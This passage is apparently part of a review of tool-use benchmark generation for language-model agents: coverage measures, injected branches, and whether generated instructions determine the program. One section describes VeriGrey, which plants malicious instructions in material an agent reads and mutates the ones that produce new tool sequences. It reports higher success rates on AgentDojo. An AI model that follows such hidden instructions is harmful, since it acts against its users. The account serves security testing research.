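A language model might do better if given the state machine and told to cover it systematically. *An Empirical Evaluation of Using Large Language Models for Automated Model-Based Test* (Sanli, Kilincceker and Cetinkaya, 2026) tried this with five models from late 2025 and earlier. It gave each model a graph of states and transitions and asked for test paths that visit every transition. The four graphs ranged from a traffic light with 18 transitions to a web platform with 259. The baseline was GraphWalker, a program that generates such paths by walking through the graph.

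Claude Opus 4.5 did best. With one of the prompts, it covered an average of 96.3% of the transitions in about 300 steps per graph. GraphWalker's faster algorithm covered all of them in 524 steps. The comparison somewhat favours Claude, because the last few transitions can take many steps to reach.

Shorter paths are useful only if they are valid. Claude's 225 paths for a banking website covered the whole graph, but only 46 of them passed. When a path contained an impossible step, the evaluation program restarted from a known state and kept counting. That is a reasonable way to measure partial success, but a path with an impossible step can't serve as a reference program.

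The results also varied a lot. With a different prompt, Claude Opus 4.5's coverage of the banking website was 0%. Gemini 2.5 Pro covered every transition in two graphs and none in a third. Spelling the strategy's name "quick_random" instead of "quick random" noticeably improved the success rate of all five models. Sanli and colleagues ran each combination only once, so some of these differences may be luck.

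The GPT models initially tried to write Python scripts instead of test paths, and Sanli and colleagues had to tell them not to. A script would be the better choice for generating reference programs, because it can check every step against the graph and list exactly which transitions are still missing. A current model could easily write one.

### Novelty and plausibility

StateGen favours new combinations of calls, whether or not anyone would want them. A state machine for ElevenLabs might allow a program that turns text into speech and then isolates the voice, although freshly generated speech has no background noise to remove. Such a task can test whether a model follows instructions when no familiar pattern helps it, but a failure is weaker evidence of how the model would handle an ordinary request. StateGen leaves the agents that write the instruction to judge whether a program is natural,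 and they can reject it.

TASTE filters out such combinations early, so it depends on the judge's standard for what is normal. For example, a customer might cancel a flight and immediately rebook it because the fare has dropped. A judge that sees only the tool names might reject this as pointless. Each rejection makes the triple rarer in later samples, leaving fewer chances to correct the mistake. Clustering adds to the effect because it picks the typical members of each group. The suite may therefore contain few of the odd but legitimate requests that assistants sometimes get.

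A generator could avoid part of this trade-off by sampling for novelty and using the judge only to label the finished programs. Developers could then keep the unusual tasks and report a model's results on them separately. The labels would still reflect the judge's biases, but a wrong label would no longer remove a valid test.

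## What does a coverage figure guarantee?

If a suite has full adjacent transition coverage, every ordered pair of calls occurs at least once in its reference programs. A model may still solve a task with different calls, and it may handle a pair correctly in one task and wrongly in another. Low coverage is easier to interpret, because a missing pair is a combination that no task was built to test.

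### Which criteria imply which

A developer can count many things besides adjacent pairs. The examples in this table are for a session service that can only create, read and delete records.

| Criterion | Example of what the suite must contain | Example of what it can still miss |
|---|---|---|
| Every tool | A deletion | A read directly after a deletion |
| Every adjacent pair | A read directly after a creation | A read of the record just created |
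| Every producer–consumer pair | A read that uses the identifier from a creation | Two deletions in a row |
| Every run of three calls | Create, delete, read | A mistake that appears only after ten calls |
| Every parameter region | An empty title, an ordinary one and the longest allowed | A particular order of calls |
| Every state | No records, one record and two records | Any read or deletion |

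Some of these criteria imply others. A suite that contains every run of three calls also contains every adjacent pair, and a suite that contains every adjacent pair also contains every tool.

Covering every adjacent pair doesn't guarantee covering every producer–consumer pair, or vice versa. The single trace create, read, delete passes a new identifier to both of the calls that can use one, but it contains only two of the nine adjacent pairs. If the service starts with some records, a suite can contain all nine adjacent pairs while every read and deletion uses one of those records. Such a suite never tests whether a model can pass on an identifier it has just received.

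A suite that covers every parameter region must call every tool that has parameters, but it can call them in any order. A suite can cover every state without calling every tool, because two creations take an empty service through all three states in the table. Covering every adjacent pair of calls doesn't guarantee covering every state, because all nine pairs can occur with no more than two records. A suite with full pair coverage may therefore never test whether a model can find the right record among fifty.

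### What a small suite can reach

A trace of five calls contains four adjacent pairs and three runs of three calls. The table shows the smallest number of such traces that could cover everything, assuming that the API allows every order.

| Calls in the API | Adjacent pairs | Traces needed | Runs of three | Traces needed | Sequences of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25 | 7 | 125 | 42 | 3,125 |
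| 6 | 36 | 9 | 216 | 72 | 7,776 |
| 14 | 196 | 49 | 2,744 | 915 | 537,824 |
| 50 | 2,500 | 625 | 125,000 | 41,667 | 312,500,000 |

If StateEval's 40 tasks for the Session Service were straight traces, they would contain 160 adjacent pairs, more than enough to cover all 25 possible pairs. They would contain only 120 sequences of length three, so they would miss at least five of the 125 possible ones. They would include at most 40 of the 3,125 possible sequences of length five, or 1.3%. Branches add a few more sequences, but don't change these figures much.

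Testing every tool in a large API even once can be hard. In *Agent Seer* (Karumuri, Vemula and Lopes Pegna, 2026), a language model wrote test scenarios from seven MCP specifications with 14 to 64 tools each. The scenarios covered every tool only for the small and medium specifications.

Impossible pairs lower the highest score a suite can reach. If the session service could hold just one record at a time, only five of the nine adjacent pairs could occur, and a perfect suite would score 56%. Finding the highest possible score for a real API requires an accurate model of the API's behaviour.

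The generator could leave out the pairs that its state machine forbids, but the score would then depend on whether the state machine is correct. If the state machine wrongly allows only one record, a suite that covers the five remaining pairs would score 100%, although the real service allows all nine.

### The case for covering pairs

Combinatorial testing, a method for choosing a few tests from a huge number of possible settings, makes covering pairs look more worthwhile. Suppose a flight search has ten filters, each of which can be on or off. There are 1,024 possible settings, but six well-chosen tests include all four on–off combinations of every pair of filters. If a bug depends on two filters, at least one of the six tests will trigger it. The method relies on a pattern in bug reports for ordinary software, where most recorded faults depend on one or two factors and very few depend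 on more than a handful.

Some mistakes by language models fit this pattern. In StateEval, for example, attempts to read missing records depend on what an earlier call did to the record. But a software bug usually causes a failure every time its conditions occur, whereas a language model may fail only sometimes.

Suppose a model mishandles a read after a deletion one time in five, independently each time. A suite with one such pair has a 20% chance of exposing the problem, and it would need 14 to raise the chance to 95%. The 160 pairs in 40 five-call traces, spread evenly over 25 kinds, give about six occurrences of each kind and a 74% chance. Running every task several times would help, but it wouldn't vary the wording.

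Task length also affects how many tasks a model completes, even when two test sets contain the same pairs. A model that gets each call right 98% of the time will complete about 90% of five-call tasks but only 74% of fifteen-call tasks.

Many failures also have little to do with which calls occur together. *FLARE* (2026) describes a tool for testing applications in which several language-model agents work together. The tool found 61 failures in 16 applications. In the largest group, 15 failures, agents departed from their instructions. For example, one agent was supposed to analyse property listings in Rome but used data for Milan. Only four failures involved agents acting in the wrong order, and wrong order alone explained only 2% of the failed checks in MANTRA. Pair coverage takes few resources and is a reasonable minimum, but the argument from combinatorial testing seems much weaker for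 language models than for ordinary programs.

### Coverage and faults in ordinary software

Code coverage is the share of a program's lines or branches that its tests run. Researchers have long asked whether test suites with higher coverage find more faults. Larger suites usually have higher coverage and more chances to find a fault, so a fair comparison must account for size.

In 2014, Inozemtseva and Holmes studied coverage and fault detection in 31,000 test suites for five Java systems. According to *Silent Success* (2026), they found only a low to moderate correlation between the two once they controlled for suite size, and concluded that coverage should not be a quality target. Later results vary. *On the Effectiveness of Snapshot Testing* (2026) cites a study by Kochhar and colleagues that found a moderate correlation in one large system and a strong one in another. It also cites Chekam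 and colleagues, who found that fault detection rises markedly only once coverage is high.

Part of the disagreement probably comes from how much the suites differ in coverage. *Evaluating the effectiveness of class-level LLM-generated test suites in Python* (2026) compares line coverage with the mutation score, the share of small, deliberately introduced faults that a suite detects. The correlation was only 0.11, but nearly all the suites had close to full coverage, so there was little variation in coverage to correlate with the mutation score.

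Xiong, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests*, measured the developers' own tests for ten open-source agents. Line coverage of the ordinary code that handles a language model's output ranged from 5% to 93%. Their figures give a correlation of 0.97 between line coverage and mutation score. Some of this correlation is automatic, since a test can't detect a fault in a line it never runs, and the figures don't control for suite size. Still, the two results together suggest that coverage can separate a poor suite from a decent one, but not two suites that both cover almost everything.

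The correlation between coverage and the detection of real bugs also depends on how the test suites are grouped. In *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* (2026), the correlations stayed below 0.5 when all the suites were pooled, but were moderate to strong when results were averaged for each language model that had written the tests.

A test must also detect the fault that it triggers. In *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs*, Hamidi, Konstantinou and colleagues (2026) collected incorrect programs written by language models. They removed the easy faults and kept the hardest one for each task, which left 6,066 faults. They then selected generated tests that reached the highest possible coverage. The suites selected for branch coverage made 38.9% of the faulty programs produce a wrong result but detected only about 1–2% of the faults,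 mainly because the expected results in the tests were wrong.

These rates would be higher for ordinary faults, and a recorded run gives StateGen a better source of expected results. But a tool-use test also has to provoke a mistake and catch it, and a coverage figure describes only the tasks that might provoke one.

Code coverage measures how much of the software under test has run. Here the software under test is a language model, but adjacent transition coverage measures the variety of the reference programs. Even a strong correlation for code coverage therefore might not carry over to adjacent transition coverage.

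In *Prompt Coverage Adequacy*, Tambon and Chenouard (2026) propose a somewhat closer measure, based on how much of a written task description the tests cover. When they used it to guide test generation, they found over 30% more faults than with code coverage. But they were testing code that a language model had written from the description, not a model's use of tools.

### AgentAssay's five measures

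*AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) proposes coverage measures for agents. It checks whether an agent has become worse after a change to its instructions, tools or language model. Its coverage measures are based on what the agent did during the tests, whereas adjacent transition coverage is based on the reference programs.

| Measure | Definition |
|---|---|
| Tools | Share of the available tools that the agent called |
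| Decision paths | Number of different sequences of actions and tools, divided by an estimate of how many are possible |
| States | 1 − *e*^(−*n*/*λ*), where *n* is the number of different simplified states that occurred and *λ* is the number expected |
| Boundaries | Share of the parameters' extreme values that the agent used |
| Models | Share of the intended language models that the developers tested |

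The overall score is the geometric mean of the five measures (the fifth root of their product), so a zero on any measure makes the score zero. The score also depends on choices that are hard to justify. For example, if 50 states have occurred, state coverage is 63% with *λ* = 50 but 39% with *λ* = 100. Bhardwaj acknowledges that finding a suitable *λ* requires testing.

The estimate of possible paths comes from ecology, where researchers use the same formula, called Chao1, to estimate how many species they have not yet seen. If the tests have produced *d* different paths, of which *f*₁ occurred once and *f*₂ occurred twice, the estimated total is

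*d* + *f*₁² / (2*f*₂).

Suppose the tests have produced 30 paths, 12 of which occurred once and 6 twice. The estimated total is 30 + 144/12 = 42, so coverage is 71%. If the next test produces a new path, the estimated total rises to 31 + 169/12 ≈ 45, and coverage falls to 69%. Bhardwaj recognises that a useful new test can lower the score and shows that the effect fades as tests accumulate. The formula also extrapolates only from the paths that occurred, so if the tests never ask for a refund, the estimate contains no information about how many refund paths exist.

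When coverage is measured from the agent's own behaviour, an agent that calls unnecessary tools or calls tools in unusual sequences raises the figure, even though the tasks are no more varied. This makes it hard to compare the coverage of suites run on different agents.

Bhardwaj also proposes that a suite with higher coverage on all five measures will, on average, find at least as many faults, and cites the paper's experiments as confirmation. The relevant experiments consist of 5,250 runs with five models, including 750 for coverage analysis. The paper reports their token counts, costs and response times, but it gives no coverage figures and doesn't compare coverage with faults found. In a further experiment on the cost of testing, the agents passed every test, so the results can't show whether coverage predicts failures. Bhardwaj says experiments with deliberately introduced faults are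 still in preparation.

### Do varied tool sequences expose more failures?

Huang and colleagues chose varied pair transitions, hoping to make the test more thorough, but no published study seems to have measured whether suites with higher tool-sequence coverage find more failures in agents. Keren and colleagues found that models scored lower on their more varied tasks, but they had also deliberately made these tasks harder, with less cooperative customers and misleading database records. It isn't clear how much of the drop came from the variety.

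The closest evidence comes from security testing. Zhang, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *VeriGrey*, who include two of the researchers behind the energy schedule for fuzzing, looked for successful prompt injections. These are instructions hidden in material that an agent reads, such as an email or a web page, which trick it into doing something its user didn't ask for. VeriGrey works as follows:

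1. It gives the agent an ordinary task and places a malicious instruction in something the agent will read.
2. It records the sequence of tools that the agent calls, including their arguments.
3. If the sequence is new, it keeps the instruction as a starting point for further variants.
4. It makes more variants of an instruction that led to a new tool, a new transition between tools or a new sequence.

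Zhang and colleagues used tool sequences rather than code coverage because an agent may run the same surrounding code when it reads a file and when it overwrites one, even though the consequences are very different.

Zhang and colleagues tested VeriGrey on AgentDojo, a benchmark with simulated email, banking, travel and messaging services. For each of 97 ordinary tasks, the system had up to 100 runs to make the agent carry out a set of malicious goals. With GPT-4.1 as the language model, it achieved 70.7% of the goals, compared with 59.6% when they switched off the feedback from tool sequences. The difference was largest for the hardest goals, where it achieved 43.3% with the feedback and 21.6% without it.

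This shows that looking for new tool sequences can help a search find failures, but not that a finished suite with higher coverage is better. VeriGrey could react to each run, while StateGen chooses its programs before any model attempts them. Switching off the feedback also changed how many variants VeriGrey made of each instruction, so novelty may not explain the whole difference. Hidden malicious instructions are also quite different from the ordinary requests in a tool-use benchmark.

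A direct test would be fairly simple. Researchers could run several models on a few hundred generated tasks, each with the same number of calls, then draw many random suites of 40 tasks from them. If suites with more adjacent pairs exposed more kinds of failure, neither the number of tasks nor their length could explain the difference. The same data could show whether producer–consumer pairs predict failures better than adjacent pairs do.

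## What do inserted branches add to a test?

A trace without branches makes the same calls whatever the API returns, but real programs often do different things depending on a value. StateGen, by Huang and colleagues, therefore inserts an if-else branch into many of its traces, a step called control-flow injection.

### How StateGen adds a branch

StateGen builds the two sides of a branch one after the other:

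1. It picks a random point at which to split the trace, or picks the option of not splitting it.
2. When the trace reaches that point, StateGen copies the trace generator, including its state schema.
3. The original generator continues until its trace has five calls. The calls after the split form the "if" side.
4. StateGen passes the updated counts of pair transitions to the copy.
5. The copy continues from the split until its own trace has five calls. Its calls after the split form the "else" side.

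The copy has to keep the state as it was at the split, because a record created on the "if" side won't exist when the program takes the "else" side. It gets the newer counts so that it favours combinations the "if" side didn't use.

If the two sides of a branch share their first *k* calls, the program contains 10 − *k* calls, but each run makes only five of them. StateEval's programs contain 7.16 calls on average. A branch adds at most five calls, so at least 43% of the programs must have one.

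StateGen's branch condition compares the most recent local variable at the split with the value that variable has when the program runs. StateGen keeps this value in a separate variable, declared in an initialization block at the top of the program. Changing the declared value makes the comparison false, so the program takes the other branch.

### One program, two runs

Here is a simplified program of this kind for a session service that starts empty:

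```
# Initialization block
title_1 = "cohort A"
title_2 = "cohort B"
check_title = "cohort A"

# Program
a = create_session(title=title_1)
r = get_session(id=a.id)
if r.title == check_title:
    delete_session(id=a.id)
    b = create_session(title=title_2)
    x = get_session(id=b.id)
    RESULT = [x]
else:
    b = create_session(title=title_2)
    x = get_session(id=a.id)
    y = get_session(id=b.id)
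    RESULT = [x, y]
```

StateGen runs the program once as it stands and once with a different `check_title`, and records both outcomes.

| | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|
| `check_title` | cohort A | cohort C |
| Comparison | true | false |
| Calls after the split | delete A, create B, read B | create B, read A, read B |
| Records left on the server | B | A and B |
| `RESULT` | B | A and B |

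The instruction should mention `check_title` without giving its value, so the model under test has to write a program that handles both cases. If the model writes only the `if` branch, its program passes the first run and fails the second.

Nothing else in the program uses `x` or `y`. StateGen gathers such unused return values into the `RESULT` variable so that the test can check them. Reading a record doesn't change the database, so without `RESULT`, a model could skip both reads on the "else" side and still pass by leaving the right records on the server.

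The second run changes `check_title`, but the service still returns "cohort A" as `r.title`, the same value as `title_1`. A model could therefore pass both runs by comparing `title_1` with `check_title`, without reading the record before the branch. This program can't show whether a model bases its decision on an API's reply. A model can't take this shortcut when only the API can supply the compared value, for example when that value is the result of a long computation.

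StateGen makes the second run only if the program can reach the other side of the branch. Suppose the condition compared `r.title` with `title_1`. Changing `title_1` would also change the title of the new record, so the two would still match. The "else" side would be dead code, which never runs.

### What a branch tests

To write both sides of a branch correctly, a model has to track two possible states, whereas a straight trace has only one state at each step. In the example, record A is gone on the "if" side but still exists on the "else" side, so the same read would fail on one side and succeed on the other. The branch also gives the program seven adjacent pairs of calls instead of four.

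Huang and colleagues allow only one split per program to save computation, though repeating the split would produce nested branches. As they describe the procedure, the two sides never rejoin, so no later call has to work regardless of which side ran. The programs have no loops or error handling. Huang and colleagues don't report separate results for tasks with and without a branch, so it isn't clear whether branches make the tasks harder.

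A more serious weakness is that the condition has no purpose. StateGen chooses a variable because it is recent, not because a user would care about its value. Few people would store a session under a title, read it back, and delete it if the title equals some other variable.

Nobody could guess such a condition, so the instruction has to state it: if the title equals `check_title`, do this, otherwise do that. The model then only has to translate the sentence into code. It doesn't have to notice that there are two cases or work out what to do in each. A request such as "make sure there is a session called cohort A" would test these skills better, because the model would have to realise that it should look for the session first and create one only if there is none.

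### Programs that call tools

Many agents never need to write a branch, because they make one call at a time and choose the next after seeing the result. In programmatic tool calling, the model instead writes a program that makes several calls, and it normally sees only the program's output, so it has to write any branches in advance.

*Programmatic tool calling*, part of Anthropic's documentation for its Claude models, explains how this works. Claude writes Python code that calls the tools as functions, and the code pauses at each call until the developer's application supplies the result. One example checks a file's size, then reads the whole file if it is small and a summary if it is large. Unlike StateGen's conditions, this one depends on the tool's result and has an obvious purpose. Other examples query sales for five regions in a loop, or check servers one by one and stop at the first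 healthy one.

The savings from programmatic calling depend on the task. On a project management benchmark with 75 tools, Anthropic found that it cut billed input by about 38% without changing accuracy. On τ²-bench, where each turn involves only one or two calls in sequence, scores stayed the same and costs rose by about 8%.

OpenAI's *Programmatic Tool Calling* describes a similar feature in which models write JavaScript. It recommends programs for stages with predictable control flow, such as filtering or combining many results, and direct calls when each result requires fresh judgment. It also recommends direct calls by default for anything that changes data, to keep it clear what the user has authorised. Many of StateEval's session tasks create and delete records, so they test a kind of program that OpenAI advises against by default. OpenAI also suggests limiting retries after temporary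 failures and designing tools so that repeated calls do no harm, but StateGen's programs don't test either practice.

*The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* (Patel, Sen and colleagues, 2026) compared the two ways of calling tools on 309 tasks from the Berkeley leaderboard. Eleven of the 14 models did at least as well with programs. The other three, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 mini, scored 20 to 27 percentage points lower because they wrote the characters `\n` in their scripts instead of starting a new line, which caused syntax errors. A low score on a test that requires code can therefore result from a formatting error rather than a poor understanding of the API.

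The functions in Patel and colleagues' programs contact no service and only return their own arguments, so these tasks can't measure how well models write branches that depend on results. In chained tasks, the model had to work out the intermediate values itself and write them into the script. Programs still had an advantage of 18.8 percentage points on chains of at least 12 calls.

### Branches from existing workflows

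Branches can also come from workflows that people have designed, instead of being inserted at random. *MCPGen* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) starts from public templates for n8n, a platform for automating office tasks, and rebuilds them as 100 MCP projects with simulated services and an average of 9.1 tools each. In one project, a tool drafts a reply to a customer's WhatsApp message, and another tool checks whether a person needs to handle the case. The workflow then either sends the reply or passes the case to a person.

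The projects have three levels of difficulty. The 17 easy workflows have three to five steps, the 50 medium ones have six to ten steps with branching, and the 33 hard ones have at least eleven steps with nested conditions or parallel paths. The workflows may not always fit these descriptions, because the medium example printed in the paper has no branches and the hard one has only one condition.

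Models had to do three things, without a chance to run their work and correct it:

| Task | Measure | Best result |
|---|---|---|
| Put shuffled steps back in order and reconnect them | Combined score for order and connections | 88.5% (Gemini 3 Flash) |
| Write missing tools | Tools that pass their own tests | 63.8% (Claude Sonnet 4.5) |
| Write missing tools | Projects that pass with all the new tools together | 45% (Claude Haiku 4.5) |
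| Complete a workflow from its first half and write the program that runs it | Workflows that run successfully | 57% (Gemini 3 Pro) |

Yang and colleagues conclude that the main difficulty is making the parts work together. The gap between 63.8% and 45% is weak evidence for this, because a project with nine tools can fail if any one of them is wrong, even if correct tools always fit together. The failed workflows are better evidence. Of the 743 failures that left a diagnostic record, 31.9% came from calls whose arguments violated a tool's schema, 24.8% from syntax or import errors, and 13.5% from errors in logic or control flow. A program assigned these labels, so they are only a rough guide.

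Another reason the figure for control flow may be too low is that a single run takes only one side of a branch, so a workflow can run successfully even if the other side is broken. Running both sides, as StateGen does, would catch some of these mistakes.

### Long programs and unannounced failures

*I-PTC* (Mao, Cao and colleagues, 2026) introduces PTC-Bench, a set of 240 handwritten tasks that use ten simulated services, including calendars, maps, grocery delivery and payments. In one task, a user has gift cards for several grocery shops and wants to buy everything on a list while spending as little cash as possible. Not every shop stocks every item. The user doesn't ask for a loop or a condition, but a program that solves the task would naturally contain both.

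The tasks are also much longer than StateEval's. The 100 main tasks take a median of 51 API calls, and 38% of them take at least 100. In another 70 tasks, the user asks a follow-up question that depends on the earlier results, such as which meeting times become available if one person drops out.

The remaining 70 tasks contain a hidden failure. For example, the first request for a user's payment history returns an internal error, while the second succeeds. Neither the instruction nor the documentation mentions this, so the model has to work out from the error message that it should try again. The test checks only the final answer and, where relevant, the final state of the services, so a model can retry either within its program or by running a new one after seeing the error.

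Mao and colleagues tested three ways for models to call tools: one at a time, through programs that each started in a fresh environment, and through I-PTC. In I-PTC, a model writes a short piece of code, reads the output, and continues with the same variables, as in a notebook. I-PTC also lets the model look up tool descriptions when it needs them and adds notes about past errors to the documentation.

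| Model | One call at a time | Separate programs | I-PTC |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 18.6% | 71.5% | 80.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.9% | 82.8% | 82.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 61.8% | 84.2% | 82.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 54.0% | 83.9% | 80.6% |

Programs greatly helped all four models, but I-PTC's further gain was clear only for GPT-5.4. GPT-5.4 scored low with single calls partly because it stopped too early, after about 31 calls per task compared with 83 when it wrote separate programs. The interface used for the GPT models also didn't allow them to reason while using tools. Very small models gained nothing from programs, and in the Qwen3.5 family only models with at least 4 billion parameters benefited.

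GPT-5.4 solved 78.0% of the tasks with hidden failures when it used separate programs and 85.7% when it used I-PTC. Both rates are higher than its 62.3% and 71.0% on the main tasks. But the two groups contain different requests, so measuring how much difficulty the failures add would require running the same tasks without them.

With I-PTC, 61% of GPT-5.4's pieces of code needed variables, imports or functions from earlier ones. A model that works this way can look at a result and then write code only for the case that applies. A branch like StateGen's therefore mainly tests whether a model can plan for both cases before seeing any results. This ability matters more for a program that will run unattended than for an agent that can check results as it works.

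Other benchmarks focus more on failure. In *APIFlow-Bench* (2026), each task starts with something already broken, such as a nightly data download whose access token has expired. *Bench2Robust* (2026) describes a stress test in which each call has a 40% chance of going wrong, so a sequence of five calls would avoid all failures only about 8% of the time. Calls can go wrong in nine ways, some of which, such as returning outdated data, raise no error that a program could catch.

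StateGen could produce more natural branches by using the guards in its state machine. For example, a program could search for a session, read it if it exists, and create it if it doesn't. To run both sides, the generator would change the starting state instead of a comparison value, so a model would have to use the service's reply to choose the right side. To test retries, the local service could return an error on the first call, as in PTC-Bench, and the reference program could repeat the call.

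## Does the written instruction still determine the program?

StateGen keeps only programs that run, but the model under test never sees the program, only an instruction that a language model wrote from it. A successful run of the program is no evidence that the instruction describes the same task.

Running the program a second time doesn't test whether the written instruction determines it. *ToolSpace* (2026) describes a generator in which a language model writes an instruction from a chain of calls, leaving out the tools' names and the order of the calls. The generator then runs the chain again from the starting state and keeps the task if the results pass a set of checks. This confirms that the chain works and that the checks accept it, but the second run doesn't use the instruction, so a task could pass even if its instruction asks for something else.

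### A writer and a critic

StateGen uses two GPT-4.1 agents to translate a program into an instruction. The writer receives the program with its initialization block and drafts an instruction. The critic either accepts the draft, points out specific faults and suggests improvements, or declares that nobody could write a natural instruction for this program. After criticism the writer tries again, for at most three rounds. Huang and colleagues don't say what happens to an instruction that the critic still faults after the last round.

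The writer's prompt sets three requirements for the instruction. It must be unambiguous, so that a reader could reproduce the program accurately. It must be natural, like the requests developers usually give to language models. It must also be non-redundant, giving only essential information and leaving the model under test to infer the rest.

It is hard to be unambiguous while also being natural and brief. Take this program for the session service:

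```
a = create_session(title=title_1)
b = create_session(title=title_2)
delete_session(id=a.id)
x = get_session(id=b.id)
RESULT = [x]
```

Here are three possible instructions for it:

| Instruction | What it leaves open |
|---|---|
| Create a session titled `title_1` and another titled `title_2`. Delete the first by its identifier. Read the second by its identifier and put the record in a list called `RESULT`. | Almost nothing |
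| Store `title_1` and `title_2`, then delete the older session and show me what's left. | Whether "what's left" includes sessions that were already on the server |
| Make sure there's a session called `title_2` but none called `title_1`, and show it to me. | Whether to create a session called `title_1` at all |

The last instruction sounds the most natural, but on an empty server a model can satisfy it with two calls instead of four. Creating a session only to delete it achieves nothing, so a model given only a goal won't do it. Randomly assembled programs often contain such steps, and a model will reproduce them only if the instruction spells them out.

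### What the human readers rejected

Huang and colleagues generated 60 programs for each API, and three of them read all 180 programs with their instructions. They rejected 7 pairs for the session service, 12 for PyTorch and 8 for ElevenLabs, so 27 pairs (15%) were faulty despite the automatic critic. The higher rate for PyTorch could be due to chance, since each API had only 60 pairs. For StateEval, they then randomly drew 40 of the remaining pairs for each API.

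Some of the rejected instructions were ambiguous or unnatural. Others contained the variables' initial values instead of just their names. In a task with a branch, a model may then follow the instruction by writing the given value of `check_title` into its program, but fail the second run because StateGen changes that value.

The readers saw the program alongside the instruction. Someone who knows the program can easily read the intended meaning into a vague sentence, so the true share of faulty instructions may be higher than 15%. A stricter check would give readers only the instruction and the documentation and ask them what the program should do.

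### Instructions that dictate the program

An instruction can also reveal too much of the program. StateEval's instructions average 717 tokens (words or pieces of words), not counting the API documentation, while the reference code averages 442. This isn't unusual in itself, since instructions are also longer than solutions in HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, where instructions average 131 tokens and solutions average 54.

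StateEval's instructions use about 100 tokens for each call in the program, compared with 31 for the Berkeley tasks that Huang and colleagues examined and 39 for BigCodeBench, whose tasks call functions from many Python libraries. Some of StateEval's extra text describes variables, branch conditions and the contents of `RESULT`. But the writer translates programs "generally step-by-step", so the order of the sentences mostly reveals the order of the calls. Such a test may measure how well a model turns prose into code more than how well it plans.

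Even a step-by-step instruction leaves the model to work out the parameters and the flow of data. StateEval's programs have an average of five variables that carry the output of one call into another. An instruction to flatten a tensor and pass it through a linear layer names both operations, but the model still has to work out how many input features the layer needs. Models often got this wrong in the tests, and their programs crashed because the shapes didn't match.

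The reply is less convincing for the session service, where "Delete the session you have just created" makes clear exactly which identifier to use. Huang and colleagues also measured data flow in the reference code, so their figures can't show how much of it the instructions specified. Giving models two instructions for the same program, one with the steps and one with only the goal, would show how much the steps help.

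### Requests that state a goal

Other generators add a step that removes procedural detail. Lee, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) found in *Simulate to Generalize* that tasks written from API specifications sometimes suffer from "procedural verbosity", with detailed steps instead of a natural goal. In their pipeline, a language model rewrites each task as a short statement of what the user wants, and the pipeline keeps the original if a judge finds the new version invalid. *AgentOmnia* (2026) describes a similar step for programs with loops and branches. The task description derived from the code often contains implementation details, so the system writes a separate request for the model.

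A short request can still have only one right outcome if it gives a rule that can be checked against the data. In one task from *Simulate to Generalize*, the user asks to remove every item over $20 from a food-delivery cart. The model has to log in, look at the cart, and find the ribeye at $28.99 and the salmon at $24.50, neither of which the request mentions.

When there is no such rule, leaving a step out of the request can also leave out a choice. Crouse, Abdelaziz and colleagues (2026), in *Simulating Complex Multi-Turn Tool Calling Interactions in Stateless Execution Environments*, deliberately hide some calls from the request. In their example, a program looks up a film's showtimes and books a ticket for the first showing. The explicit request asks for both steps. The shorter one asks only for a ticket to the film, so the model has to infer that it needs the showtimes, but the request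 no longer specifies which showing to book. This does little harm in training data, which is what Crouse and colleagues generate. But a test that compared the bookings would fail a model for choosing the second showing, or for asking the user which one to book.

Testing through conversation can avoid part of this problem. In TASTE, a simulated customer receives the full instruction, and the assistant under test learns only what the customer tells it. The instruction can therefore be complete even if the customer's opening request is vague.

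Keren and colleagues first generate a clear version of each task and then a harder one, which can reintroduce ambiguity. In the clear version of an airline task, the customer chooses flights HAT500 and HAT600. In the harder version, the customer wants an economy-class connection through Chicago on June 5. This request has one right answer only if the database contains exactly one suitable connection.

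### Solving the task with hints

TASTE tests whether a task can be solved by having an agent, the verifier, attempt it. Without any help, a good agent might fail a valid task because it is hard. With the complete reference program, the agent could copy the calls and ignore the conversation. Keren and colleagues therefore give it partial hints:

1. TASTE takes the calls in the reference program and shuffles them.
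2. It hides 30% of the arguments in each call, rounded up. A call with up to three arguments loses one, and a call with four loses two.
3. The verifier receives these hints and talks to the simulated customer.
4. The task passes if the verifier reaches the correct final state. It gets two attempts.

If a task fails, a language model tries to repair it, and TASTE generates it again from scratch if the repair doesn't work.

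Keren and colleagues measured the verifier's accuracy on tasks from τ²-bench that other researchers had since reviewed. They counted a task as invalid if the reviewers had changed an action or substantially rewritten the instruction, and as valid if the reviewers had left it unchanged. Precision is the share of tasks the verifier passed that were valid, and recall is the share of valid tasks that it passed.

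| | Airline | Shop |
|---|---|---|
| Valid tasks | 42 | 77 |
| Invalid tasks | 8 | 9 |
| Precision | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| Recall | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| Precision if every task passed | 0.84 | 0.90 |

Keren and colleagues conclude that a task that passes is almost certainly valid, but precision depends on how many tasks were valid to begin with, and most of theirs were. The figures for the shop imply that two of the nine invalid tasks passed. A generator may well produce a larger share of invalid drafts than human authors do. If half the drafts were invalid and the verifier passed valid and invalid tasks at the same rates as in the shop, only 79% of the passed tasks would be valid. The pass rate for invalid tasks is also very uncertain because there were only 17 of them in total.

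The hints can also mask a gap in the instruction. Suppose a call needs three values and the instruction omits one. The verifier sees two of the three in its hints, so if TASTE picks the hidden argument at random, the hints supply the omitted value in about two-thirds of cases.

The verifier also favours tasks it can solve. It rejected about a quarter of the valid airline tasks and a sixth of the valid shop tasks, probably the harder ones. Gemini 3 Flash both writes the original tasks and verifies them, so it may interpret a phrase as intended where another model would not.

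Keren and colleagues checked by hand the 15 final tasks that no tested model solved and found them all valid. This is good evidence that broken tasks don't explain these failures. They don't report such a check for tasks that some models solved, where a misleading instruction could still have lowered the scores.

### Removing the tool names

*DynamicMCPBench* (Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues, 2026) starts with goals, which a language model proposes for a set of live MCP servers. An agent pursues each goal with real calls, and if it succeeds, a model from a different family turns the trace into a task. The prompt for this step calls for a "fuzzy" request that omits the tools' names but keeps file paths, identifiers and web addresses. The model under test therefore has to choose the tools itself, without having to guess which file the user means.

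The task also lists the effects that a correct solution must produce. These come from the trace and can go beyond the request. One request is for a comparison of the financial health and recent performance of Apple, Microsoft and Google. It lists the latest ticker information, the most recent quarterly earnings and one year of price history. The task also requires annual balance sheets and income statements, because the agent had fetched them. "Financial health" may imply them, but a model that retrieved only what the request listed would fail.

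Kamiński and colleagues used several checks:

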